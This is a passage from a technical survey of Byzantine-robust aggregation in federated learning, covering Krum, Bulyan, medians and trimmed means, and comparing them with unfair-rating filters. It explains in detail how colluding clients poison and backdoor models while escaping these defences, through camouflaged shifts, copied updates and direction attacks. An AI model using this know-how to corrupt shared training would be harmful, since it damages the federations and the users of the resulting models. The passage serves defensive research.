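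Krum's running time grows with n²(d + log n), mostly because the server computes the distance between every pair of updates. With 50 clients there are 1,225 pairs, so for the larger digit model the server must compute about two billion squared differences, compared with 83 million additions for a plain average. Blanchard and colleagues also considered a rule that searches every group of n − f updates for the most compact one. With 50 clients and f = 10, there are about ten billion such groups.

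### The geometric median

The geometric median also compares whole updates, but its result need not be one of them. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, whereas the average minimizes the total squared distance. For the original seven updates, the geometric median is about (1.91, 1.05), close to Krum's choice, while the average is (−3, −2).

The geometric median is the point where the pulls from all clients cancel, if each client pulls toward its own update with the same force at any distance. If Y moved ten times further away in the same direction, its pull and the result would stay the same. Attackers cannot move the result arbitrarily far as long as honest clients are a majority, so the breakdown point is one half.

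A median of single numbers gives a rater no reason to exaggerate. With the geometric median, exaggerating the distance still achieves nothing, but misreporting the direction can help. Suppose 100 clients sit at the corners of a long rectangle, 25 at each of (±12, ±5), so the geometric median is (0, 0). Another client wants the median to be at (100, 100). If it reports this honestly, the median moves to about (0.62, 0.11). If it reports (100, 17), the median moves to about (0.86, 0.03), about a fifth further towards its goal. The lie works because the other clients resist a pull along the rectangle's length much less than one across its width.

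El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that there is no general limit on how much a client can gain by misreporting its update. When there are many clients, though, the gain is at most a fixed factor that depends on how unevenly the clients' preferences spread in different directions. A hospital with an interest in the shared model therefore has some incentive to misreport its update, but less than it would under an average.

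### Multi-Krum, and the weakness that led to Bulyan

Krum keeps only one client's update, so its output carries the full noise of that update. Multi-Krum keeps m updates and averages them. As Blanchard and colleagues defined it, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats on the rest until it has m updates. This takes m times as much computation as Krum. A faster version, now the usual one, computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for the repeated version and left the one-pass version as an open problem.

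For the updates in the table, one-pass Multi-Krum with m = 5 selects the five honest clients and returns their mean, (2.4, 1.6). When the colluders both send (1.1, 0), it selects them along with A, B and C, and returns (1.44, 0.8). This is 1.25 from the honest mean, compared with 2.06 for Krum. The plain average of all seven updates would be only 0.59 away, so both rules do worse than no defence against an attack this mild.

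Both versions share a weakness that doesn't show up in two-dimensional examples. If the honest clients' values for each of the d parameters scatter independently with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². The squared distance from a malicious update at the honest mean to each honest update is only about dσ². An attacker can therefore shift one parameter of that update by almost √d · σ, and the update will still score no worse than an honest one. For the larger digit model, that is a shift of nearly 1,290σ. The median of that parameter would hardly move, but Krum may adopt the whole update, including the extreme value.

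El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) described this problem in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and proposed Bulyan, which adds a check on each parameter. The server runs Krum repeatedly until it has n − 2f candidate updates, then takes a trimmed mean of their values for each parameter. With 50 clients and f = 10, there are 30 candidates, and trimming ten values from each end leaves ten to average. An attacker's update may still be among the candidates, but trimming removes its extreme values. Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so with 50 clients it tolerates up to 11 malicious ones, while Krum tolerates up to 23.

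A small federation may not be able to meet this requirement. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared nine rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten clients per round, two of them malicious, and very different data on each client. Bulyan's guarantee against two attackers requires 11 clients, one more than took part. Its accuracy, averaged over the training rounds, was 34% to 43% depending on the attack, compared with 47% to 51% for Multi-Krum. Bulyan also took 402 milliseconds per round, and Multi-Krum took 8. Plain Krum was worst, at 26% to 28%, and did no better when nobody attacked, because it uses a single client's update, which is a poor substitute for the average when clients' data differ this much.

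### Comparing the rules by κ

Breakdown points do not separate these rules, since the median, the geometric median and Krum all withstand almost half of the clients. The robustness coefficient κ, the worst-case ratio of squared error to honest variance, does. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced it in this form. Let F be the rule, let S be any group of n − f clients, and let x̄ be the mean of the group's updates. The rule has coefficient κ if, for every possible set of updates and every such group,

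‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the clients i in S).

The condition applies to every group because the server cannot identify the honest clients. The average on the right is the variance of the honest updates, summed over all d parameters. A rule with κ = 4 can produce an output twice as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update.

The coefficient κ also affects the trained model. If clients send exact gradients and the honest variance never exceeds G², Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient falls to at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks as training goes on. When all honest clients hold the same data, G is zero, so the gradient shrinks toward zero for any finite κ. Otherwise, a larger κ allows attackers to cause more error for the same amount of disagreement among honest clients.

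Allouah and colleagues calculated upper bounds on κ for Krum, the two medians and the trimmed mean, but not for Multi-Krum. In February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues published the first proof that one-pass Multi-Krum is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They use a version of the score with one more neighbour than the original.

First, the selected updates have low scores. A client's score is its average squared distance to the nearest n − f updates, counting its own. For an honest client, this is no larger than its average squared distance to the n − f honest updates. The average score of the honest clients is therefore at most twice the honest variance, and the lowest scores are no higher on average. Second, an update with a low score must lie near the honest mean. At least n − 2f of its n − f nearest updates are honest, or 30 of 40 when n = 50 and f = 10. Being close to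 those 30 limits how far the update can be from the mean of all 40 honest updates.

These steps give Krum and Multi-Krum the same limit, (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues obtain a lower limit for Multi-Krum when m is large by noting that at most f of the m selected updates are malicious, so averaging dilutes them. With 50 clients and f = 10, their limit is lower only when m is at least 25, and it is lowest at the usual choice, m = n − f = 40.

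| Rule, for n = 50 and f = 10 | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, t = 10 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 40 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1.5 | 7.8 |

The lower limits come from examples. Suppose 26 clients send 0 and 24 send 1. Krum returns 0, the majority's value. If ten of the clients that sent 0 are malicious, the honest mean is 0.6, so the squared error is 0.36, which is 1.5 times the honest variance of 0.24. Both medians also return 0, so they have the same ratio.

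Multi-Krum averages the updates it keeps, so it needs a different example. Suppose ten clients send −1, thirty send 0 and ten send a value just below +1. The −1s have slightly higher scores than the rest, so Multi-Krum drops them and returns almost 0.25. If the dropped clients are honest and the ones near +1 are malicious, the attackers have avoided removal by being slightly less extreme than the honest outliers. The honest mean is then −0.25 and the ratio is 1.33.

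Multi-Krum has a better guarantee than Krum, but their ranges overlap, so the proof does not establish that Multi-Krum is safer. The trimmed mean has the strongest guarantee in the table. However, κ does not capture the weakness that Bulyan addresses. A shift of √d · σ in one parameter has a squared length of dσ², which equals the honest variance, so a κ of 1 or more permits that error. The trimmed mean avoids it because its limit holds for each parameter separately.

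### Why no rule can go below f/(n − 2f)

The trimmed mean's lower limit, 0.33, applies to every aggregation rule, because the server must give the same answer to the same numbers, whichever clients are malicious. The limit is Chen and colleagues' bound, t/(n − f − t), which becomes f/(n − 2f) when the server assumes the correct number of malicious clients (t = f). Allouah and colleagues had already proved this case, also with clients that send only 0 or 1.

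This floor rises to 0.75 when 30% of the clients are malicious and to 2 at 40%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

A rating site faces the same problem. Suppose a seller has 40 positive ratings and ten negative ones, and the site knows that up to ten ratings may be unfair. The ten negative ratings may be bad-mouthing by competitors, in which case the seller's true record is perfect. Or the seller may have bought ten of the positive ratings, in which case a quarter of the real buyers were unhappy. A filter that guarantees the right score whenever the honest buyers agree has to report a perfect record in both cases, which is 25 percentage points too high in the second. No clustering method or threshold can tell the two cases apart, because the ratings are identical.

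The floor is a multiple of the honest variance, so it rises as honest ratings differ more. Honest buyers mostly agree about a product that either works or does not, so a good filter loses little accuracy. Honest diners disagree more about a restaurant, so even the best possible filter loses more. To get below the floor, the site needs information other than the ratings.

### iCLUB and the buyer's own experience

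Such information can come from the person who wants the score. *An Integrated Clustering-Based Approach to Filtering Unfair Multi-Nominal Testimonies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes a filter called iCLUB, which compares raters with one another, as Krum compares clients, and also with the buyer who is asking. It handles scales with any number of levels. On a five-level scale, it represents each rater's history with a seller as a point in five dimensions, where each coordinate is the share of ratings at one level. It then groups nearby points using DBSCAN, which starts from one point, adds every point within a fixed radius, and repeats this from each added point until it finds no more. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance. iCLUB keeps the raters in the buyer's cluster and discards the rest.

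In an example by Liu and colleagues, a buyer has rated 29 purchases from a seller, 17 at the lowest level, eight at the second and four at the third. Of ten other raters of the same seller, eight are dishonest and report mostly or only top ratings, and two report much the same as the buyer. With a radius of 0.3, iCLUB finds two clusters and keeps the two honest raters. Krum, applied to the same eleven points with f = 4, the largest value it allows, would return a list of only top ratings.

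In simulations with only positive and negative ratings, iCLUB's accuracy stayed stable until more than 85% of the raters were dishonest. The beta filter deteriorated steadily, and once more than half of the raters were dishonest, its score for a clearly good or bad seller was worse than an unfiltered score. If a buyer has no ratings of the seller to compare, iCLUB relies on raters who agreed with the buyer about other sellers. If the buyer has made no purchases at all, iCLUB uses the largest cluster, so it depends on an honest majority, as Krum does.

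The result also depends on the radius. Liu and colleagues found that a radius below 0.3 tended to exclude honest raters and one above 0.5 tended to admit dishonest ones. iCLUB looks for raters who resemble the buyer, so it treats a difference in taste as unfairness, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. This does the buyer little harm, because ratings from people with other tastes do little to predict the buyer's own experience.

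A central server normally has no equivalent of the buyer's purchases, because it holds no update known to be reliable. Allouah and colleagues point out that in peer-to-peer training, where clients exchange updates directly, an honest client can use its own update as the reference point, and earlier work uses this approach. The server must also produce one model for everyone, so it cannot just drop honest clients whose data are unlike the rest.

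### Rules that build on Krum

Several recent rules keep Krum's nearest-neighbour scoring but change what the server measures. In *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise Aggregation and Cosine Distance* (2025), García-Márquez and colleagues aggregate each layer separately and compare updates by angle instead of Euclidean distance. A layer has fewer parameters than the whole model, so an attacker has less room to hide a large change to one parameter.

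Tripathi and colleagues' SpectralKrum reduces the number of dimensions in a different way. The server stores its last 50 aggregated updates and uses principal component analysis to find up to 50 directions in which they varied most. It projects each new update onto these directions and runs Krum's selection on the projections, keeping the n − f − 2 updates with the lowest scores. It then removes any of the selected updates that have an unusually large component outside these directions, and averages the rest.

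In their tests it was far better than plain Krum, but it beat Multi-Krum under only one of the six attacks, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When malicious clients trained on false labels, it reached 39%, compared with 50% for Multi-Krum and 57% for the geometric median. Updates from falsely labelled data lie largely within the directions of ordinary training, so the extra check did not catch them. The method took 1.3 seconds per round, about 160 times as long as Multi-Krum.

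*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) addresses the tactic used by the two colluders who both sent (1.1, 0). Under Krum, identical updates improve each other's scores because the distance between them is zero. PRODIGY gives each client a closeness score that leaves out its f − 1 nearest neighbours as well as its f furthest, so colluders gain nothing from one another. It multiplies this by a second score, the relative spread of the client's update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, which is low when a group is suspiciously uniform. The server drops the f clients with the lowest products and averages the others, weighting higher products more. In the example, the spread between the colluders is zero, so both score zero and PRODIGY drops them.

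Ergisi and colleagues have no proof that PRODIGY is robust, but they tested it widely. One test used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and very different data on each. When the malicious clients all sent the same inconspicuous update, Krum's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, even when nearest-neighbour mixing smoothed the updates first, while PRODIGY reached 56%.

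PRODIGY was weak against a cruder attack in which each malicious client computes an honest update and reverses its sign. These updates differ from one another as much as honest ones do, so the second score does not flag them. In one test of this attack, where clients sent running averages of their gradients, PRODIGY reached 39% accuracy while a plain average reached 53%. Ergisi and colleagues measured the distances between updates during one of these runs and found a malicious update closer to one honest update than another honest update was.

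## Attacks that stay within the variance of honest updates

Honest updates differ from one another, so every aggregation rule has to tolerate some distance between updates. An attacker can move its updates as far from the others as that tolerance allows. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this can do more damage than sending a few enormous values. Its malicious clients move every parameter a small, fixed number of standard deviations from the honest mean, always in the same direction. For any one parameter, an honest client could easily have sent the same value.

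The colluders can estimate the mean and σ of every parameter without seeing the honest updates. Each one first trains as an honest client would, and they pool their results. Twelve colluders would typically misjudge the mean by about 0.29σ. Baruch and colleagues kept their shifts somewhat smaller than their formula allowed, to leave room for such errors. The method assumes that all clients draw their data from the same source.

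### How far the colluders can move a median

Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and all send the same value v for some parameter. The median of 50 values is the average of the 25th and 26th in order. If two of the 26 honest clients send values above v and the other 24 send values below it, the malicious clients take places 25 to 48 and the median is exactly v. The malicious clients therefore want the highest v that two honest clients are still likely to exceed.

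In general, they need s honest clients beyond their value, where s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f and the brackets mean rounding down. If honest values follow a bell curve, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations, the largest shift z satisfies

Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f).

With n = 50 and f = 24, s is 2 and the right-hand side is 24/26, or 0.923, so z is about 1.43.

The first version of *A Little Is Enough* divided by all 50 clients instead of the 26 honest ones, which gave 48/50, or 0.96, and a shift of 1.75σ. But the colluders all send v, so only the honest clients' updates are spread along the curve. In the published reviews (2019), one reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS guessed that the formula should count only honest clients. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives the formula in that form.

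The correction matters in practice. At 1.75σ, on average only one of the 26 honest clients lies beyond the colluders, and two or more do for about 28% of parameters. At 1.43σ, the average is two, and two or more do for about 60% of parameters, so the colluders set the median for those parameters. For the rest, the median falls a little short of their value.

The formula gives a much smaller z when fewer clients collude. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, z is 0.36, and with two out of ten it is zero. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the computed shift was ineffective in a federation of a few organisations, so its experiments used a hand-set shift above 1σ.

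### The least bias that a filter can guarantee

A better filter could not eliminate this kind of error. Suppose the server knows that honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, but doesn't know the curve's centre, which may be 0 or 2b. If the centre is 0, the malicious clients can add values on the right so that the whole collection looks like a mixture of both curves. If the centre is 2b, they can add values on the left and produce the same collection. The server returns the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least b in one of them. The more malicious clients there are, the further apart the two centres can be. With many clients and a malicious share δ, the largest possible b is

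b = σ · Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − δ)) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the curve back into a number of standard deviations.

| Malicious share δ | Error no filter can rule out, for one parameter |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ |
| 48% | 1.77σ |

The median's worst-case error equals this limit, so no filter that handles each parameter separately can guarantee a smaller error. The earlier floor of f/(n − 2f) corresponds to an error of 0.58σ when attackers make up 20% of clients, compared with 0.32σ for this limit, because the earlier floor covers honest values with any distribution.

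When 24 of 50 clients collude, sending extremely large values would move the median by about 1.77σ, while the camouflaged attack would move it by about 1.43σ. The camouflaged attack does about a fifth less damage, but its values look ordinary under any of the rules.

An error of 0.32σ would hardly matter in one parameter. If the colluders cause it in all 1,663,370 parameters of the larger digit model, the whole update is off by a Euclidean distance of about 411σ. In principle, a server can limit this error by looking at all parameters together, since the same clients deviate in every one. Krum looks at whole updates, but its distance score favours the colluders.

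### Why Krum suffers most and the plain mean least

If honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². A malicious update at the honest mean has a squared distance of only about dσ² from each honest update. Shifting it by zσ in every parameter raises that to about (1 + z²)dσ². When z is below 1, this is still less than 2dσ², so the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

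For the larger digit model, two honest updates are about 1,820σ apart. A malicious update shifted from the honest mean by half a standard deviation in every parameter is only about 1,440σ from each of them. Krum would therefore choose it, and the model would take the whole shift. One malicious client is enough, because Krum returns a single update.

Colluders who send identical updates can go further because the distances between their updates are zero. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, each Krum score sums 37 distances, and 11 of a colluder's are zero. By the same calculation, Krum selects a colluder's update for z up to about 1.36.

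In a model with d parameters, a shift of σ in every parameter has the same length as a shift of √d · σ in one parameter. Bulyan was designed to stop the second kind of shift by trimming extreme values, but trimming does little against a small shift in every parameter.

The plain mean has no selection step for the colluders to exploit, so their shift moves it only in proportion to their share of the clients. With 24 colluders among 50 clients and a shift of 1.43σ, the mean moves by 24/50 of that, about 0.69σ, which is less than half as far as the median does.

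A trimmed mean can do worse than the plain mean because it discards honest values and keeps malicious ones. Baruch and colleagues used a variant that keeps the n − 2f values closest to the median. Suppose f = 10 of n = 51 clients send values 1σ above the honest mean. This pulls the median up to about 0.31σ, only 0.69σ from the malicious values. The rule drops 20 values, on average all honest, with about 14 from the low end and six from the high end. The average of the remaining 31 is about 0.5σ too high, compared with 0.2σ for the plain mean.

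### The tests on digits and photographs

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients, the smallest number for which Bulyan tolerates 12 malicious ones. Their first model had about 80,000 parameters and recognised MNIST digits with 96.1% accuracy when nobody attacked. With 12 malicious clients and a shift of 1.5σ, Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, while plain averaging did best. Krum selected the malicious update even though 1.5σ exceeds the 1.36σ calculated earlier, but that calculation treats all honest clients as equally noisy. Bulyan uses Krum to choose 27 candidates and then trims their values. If all 12 malicious updates are among the candidates, they make up 44% of the values before trimming.

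The second model, which had about a million parameters, classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 59.6% accuracy without an attack. About 20% of the clients were malicious, and the shift was 1σ. The table lists the measured loss beside the shift that each rule should let through, calculated for ten malicious clients and normally distributed honest values.

| Rule | Calculated shift per parameter | Measured drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
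|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.20σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.50σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.83σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.00σ | 66% | 20% |

The drops are relative to the original accuracy of 59.6%, which could not fall by 66 points. The rules that let through a larger shift lost more accuracy. In a separate test without any defence, Baruch and colleagues moved the parameters of all 51 clients by the same amount. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 28.4% with a shift of 0.5σ and to 20.9% with 1σ, and the second figure is almost exactly Krum's result. MNIST accuracy was less sensitive and still reached 82.4% at 1σ. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being an easier task, on which the clients' gradients quickly come to point in similar directions and leave the attacker less variance to use.

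Smaller groups also did damage. When 5% of the clients were malicious, Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 still dropped by 33%.

Malicious clients can also hide a backdoor within the variance of honest updates, and this takes an even smaller shift. With 12 malicious clients and shifts of at most 0.2σ, the CIFAR-10 models trained with each of the three robust rules misclassified more than 80% of the images carrying the trigger, compared with 7.3% under plain averaging. Plain averaging did not have this advantage in another MNIST test, where the malicious clients used a larger shift and the backdoor worked every time.

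Plain averaging is still unsafe, because a single client can set the result to anything. Baruch and colleagues point out that one colluder could send an extreme update in case the server averages, while the others use the camouflaged attack in case it doesn't.

The published version of *A Little Is Enough* extends the main result to a third dataset, CIFAR-100, and reports a 50% loss of accuracy with less than a quarter of the clients colluding. One reviewer objected that three models on small datasets with one fixed setup were not enough to validate an attack. Another pointed out that the paper did not specify whether the malicious clients in the experiments had seen the honest updates, although a main contribution was the claim that they did not need to.

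A further objection was that the result is nearly a tautology, because the defences fail outside the conditions that their proofs assume. The NeurIPS (2019) discussion summary likewise says that some of the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting. The objection is correct about the proofs. Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be much longer than the scatter among honest updates, and the attack works where it isn't. But the experiments show that ordinary training on simple images already breaks this condition, which a server operator could not have learned from the proofs alone.

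One reviewer suggested that the attack might not break a defence called Draco, which has several clients compute the same gradient. Honest results then match, so an attacker has no variance to hide in. This suits a data centre where the operator hands out the data, but in federated learning each client's data are private, so no other client can repeat its computation.

### Attacks on direction and optimised attacks

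Even if the distance between the server's result and the honest mean is limited, the result can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the honest mean for every parameter is 0.3σ and an attack moves the result by −1σ. The result is then −0.7σ, so every parameter moves away from its best value, even though the error is no larger than the ordinary spread among clients.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, used this gap to break the coordinate-wise median and Krum, in theory and in experiments. They named the attack after the inner product, which is found by multiplying two updates parameter by parameter and adding up the results. The inner product is positive when the two updates point less than 90 degrees apart. The attack makes the inner product of the server's result and the true gradient negative.

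Later attacks search for the most damaging update that still passes as honest. *Manipulating the Byzantine*, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, sets out a general framework for this search. Two of the resulting attacks limit how far the malicious update may lie from the honest ones. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* that the malicious update stays close to the honest ones, so distance-based rules have difficulty detecting it.

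In the *FLAIR* experiments (Sharma, Chen and colleagues, 2023), such an attack with 20% malicious clients reduced accuracy from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and from 92% to 10% on MNIST, where 10% is the level of random guessing for both. These attackers knew more than those of Baruch and colleagues, since they saw the honest gradients and could know which aggregation rule the server used. The figures therefore describe a worst case that an outside attacker may not be able to reach.

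The damage that variance-based attacks can do is proportional to σ, so a server can limit it by reducing the variance of honest updates, for example by having clients send running averages of their gradients.

### Camouflage in ratings

In research on ratings, a camouflage attack usually takes place over time. In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues define it as giving fair ratings strategically, for example to build up trust before giving unfair ones. They tested it in a simulated market with 20 buyers, six of them dishonest, over 100 days. An honest and a dishonest seller competed for half of all purchases, and the dishonest buyers' ratings favoured the dishonest seller.

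Each filter's score ranges from −1, when honest buyers always chose the dishonest seller, to 1, when they always chose the honest one. The beta filter of Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska scored 0.84 against buyers who always rated unfairly, which means that about 92% of the contested purchases went to the honest seller. It scored 0.87 against camouflaged buyers, so camouflage did not help the attackers. When 14 of the 20 buyers were dishonest, camouflage weakened the attack, raising the filter's score from −0.98 against constant unfair ratings to −0.63, probably because the early fair ratings benefited the honest seller.

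Whitewashing worked much better, bringing the beta filter down to −0.48 with only six dishonest buyers. This is probably because the filter keeps a rater with a single bad rating, and each new account can supply one. Whitewashing resembles *A Little Is Enough* more closely than the camouflage attack does, because each unfair report stays within the range that honest experience could produce.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested four defenses against six attacks, and none of the defenses withstood all six. Two of them weight each rater by past reliability instead of removing raters. Most combinations that first weight raters this way and then filter them withstood all six attacks.

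The research group of Yang and Sun ran a Rating Challenge at the University of Rhode Island to study how far unfair ratings should lie from fair ones and how much they should vary among themselves. Participants competed to distort the scores of real products by inserting unfair ratings. The group then compared the entries by the variance of their unfair ratings and by their bias, which is the distance between the average unfair rating and the average fair one.

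Under a plain average, the effect of a fixed number of unfair ratings depends only on their bias, which is how far their average is from the honest average. Suppose 70 honest buyers give a product 3, 4 or 5 stars, with an average of 4, and 30 colluders want to lower it. If all the colluders give 1 star, the product's average falls to 3.1. If they all give 3 stars, it falls to 3.7. It also falls to 3.7 if half of them give 1 star and half give 5, because their ratings still average 3.

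The colluders' best mix changes when the site drops every rating more than 1.5 stars from the median. The thirty 1s then have no effect, while the thirty 3s still lower the score to 3.7. The mixture of 1s and 5s raises the score to about 4.18, because the site drops the 1s and keeps the 5s. Against this filter, the colluders do best with moderate bias and low variance. A filter that looks for clusters of identical ratings would catch the thirty 3s, so the colluders would need more variance to evade it.

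On a five-star scale, colluders cannot choose bias and variance freely. Ratings that average 1 must all be 1s, so maximum bias leaves no room for variance. Ratings that average 2 can vary, but their variance is largest only when a quarter of them are 5s. Model updates have no such limits, so colluding clients can add as much random variation as they like to a chosen bias.

In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the colluders all send the same update. This suggests an easy check for duplicates, and PRODIGY's second score penalises such uniformity. The check is weaker against attackers who add noise to make their updates differ from one another, which earlier attackers of Krum already did, according to Sharma and colleagues.

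### How many malicious clients are realistic

All of these results depend on the share of malicious clients, and Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that the shares usually assumed are unrealistic. Their example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which trains its next-word prediction with federated learning. It has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients.

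They therefore tested much smaller shares of attackers in federations of thousands of clients or more, where the server used plain averaging. Some attackers could only corrupt their training data, and others could send any update.

| Task | No attack | 0.1% corrupt their data | 0.01% send any update |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
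| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The last column supports this less well than the middle one, because a loss of nine or ten points is serious for a product in daily use. In a federation the size of Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, and known botnets have reached that size.

Their results for simple defences are stronger. With existing robust rules, attacks by 1% of the clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm-bounding protected as well as the more elaborate rules. In this method, the server scales down any update longer than a chosen maximum to that length, then averages them all. It does not try to identify malicious clients, so they gain little by making their updates look honest.

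By the calculations above, when 1% of clients are malicious, the error that no filter can rule out is 0.013σ per parameter, about a 25th of its size at 20%. If the server draws 50 clients at random for each round, on average 0.5 of them are malicious, and five or more are malicious in about one round in 7,000. One malicious client that shifts its update by 1σ moves the average by 0.02σ, while the ordinary sampling error of that average is 0.14σ. This one-round comparison understates the attack somewhat, because small shifts in one direction add up over many rounds while sampling errors partly cancel.

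In a small federation of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attacks that forge updates are unlikely here because such clients are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. They also found corrupted data completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. The contract argument is reasonable for hospitals and banks, but it addresses only how likely an attack is, not how much damage one would do. It also does not apply where anyone can join, because the share of malicious clients then depends on how hard it is to get an account.

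Later research has mostly focused on large shares of malicious clients. The 2025 tests of SpectralKrum and PRODIGY used two and three malicious clients out of ten. Xiao and colleagues emphasise robustness to high proportions of malicious clients, and *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for the case where most clients are malicious. Both methods need a sample of trusted data at the server. Such experiments are a fair test for a federation of ten organisations, but they are of little use for judging a keyboard model trained across many phones.

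Recent work does agree on which attacks remain difficult. Zhang, Liu and colleagues assess 15 attacks and 17 defences, and judge that Krum, Multi-Krum and both medians effectively mitigate crude attacks such as random noise or reversed signs. Auror, the clustering defence, is noticeably vulnerable even to these. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates as hard to detect. Like Baruch and colleagues seven years earlier, Molodtsov and colleagues explain this difficulty by saying that such attacks shift the mean the robust rules are meant to find.

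## Honest clients and raters who look like outliers

Attackers can hide among honest updates because honest updates differ from one another. Part of that difference is sampling noise, which clients can reduce by using more examples or by averaging their gradients over several rounds. The rest, called heterogeneity, lasts as long as the clients' data differ. If most users in a federation type in English, the phone of someone who types in Portuguese will keep sending unusual updates, however many examples it uses.

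Raters also differ for honest reasons. One hotel guest gives two stars because they had a worse stay than most, in a room above a nightclub, and another because they dislike old furniture. Zhang and Cohen's *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems* lists four abilities that a filter for unfair ratings should have, including allowing for different preferences. A filter that only compares each rater with the majority lacks this ability, and so do the median and Krum.

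### Accuracy lost without any attacker

Suppose 21 honest clients each send a value for one parameter, 11 of them +1 and ten of them −1. The mean is 0.05, but the median is +1. Krum also returns +1, however many malicious clients it allows for. If one client switched from +1 to −1, both rules would return −1. The best compromise between the two groups is close to 0, but Krum cannot return it because no client sent it.

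Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect on MNIST with 20 clients (24 according to their appendix), none of them malicious. They kept all the 0s, about half of the 1s, about a quarter of the 2s and so on, until the 9s were 500 times rarer than the 0s. They then sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal slice of the sorted list. About half of the clients held only 0s, about a quarter held only 1s, and a single client held every image of the digits 5 to 9.

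Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with the three robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. The accuracy figures understate this damage because the test images had the same imbalance. A model that recognises only 0s and 1s scores about 75% on such a test, but would score about 20% on a test with equal numbers of each digit. For a model that also recognises 2s, the scores are about 88% and 30%.

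When clients held random samples of the data instead, all three rules came within about one percentage point of plain averaging. Using more images per update would not have helped with the sorted data, because a client that has only images of 0s computes a gradient for 0s however many images it uses.

### Copying an honest client

An attacker can create this kind of imbalance on purpose. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all the malicious clients pick one honest client and send copies of its update in every round. The server cannot reject the copies based on their content without also rejecting the original. To choose a target, the colluders spend roughly the first pass through the data finding the direction in which honest updates vary most, then pick the client whose updates lie furthest along it. They must be able to see the honest updates, unlike the colluders in *A Little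 Is Enough*.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them malicious. This time they used equal numbers of each digit, sorted so that each honest client held mostly one digit. Plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, the geometric median 78.9%, the median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%. When honest clients held random samples, every rule stayed above 90%, since copying a client with typical data does little harm.

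An example from their appendix helps explain the median's result. Each of 20 honest clients sends +1 or −1 at random for every parameter, and five colluders copy client 1. The median of the 25 values then agrees with client 1 on about 92% of the parameters. Without the colluders, it would agree on 50%, disagree on 32% and be 0 on the rest. Under plain averaging, the copies raise client 1's weight from 5% to 24%, but the other honest clients keep the remaining 76%.

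In rating systems, the counterpart is ballot stuffing or bad-mouthing that repeats a genuine opinion. Suppose ten diners give a restaurant 5 stars and ten give it 2, and a competitor adds five more 2s from accounts it controls. The average falls from 3.5 to 3.2 and the median from 3.5 to 2. Any filter based only on the ratings that keeps the genuine 2s also keeps the false ones. The competitor's ratings are unfair because the account holders never ate there, but showing this requires outside evidence, such as receipts.

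Identical model updates suggest copying, unlike identical star ratings, because two honest clients will almost never send the same million numbers. But the server can't tell which client sent the original, so a rule such as PRODIGY would penalise the copied client along with the copiers. Colluders can also avoid exact matches by adding a little noise to each copy.

### Bucketing

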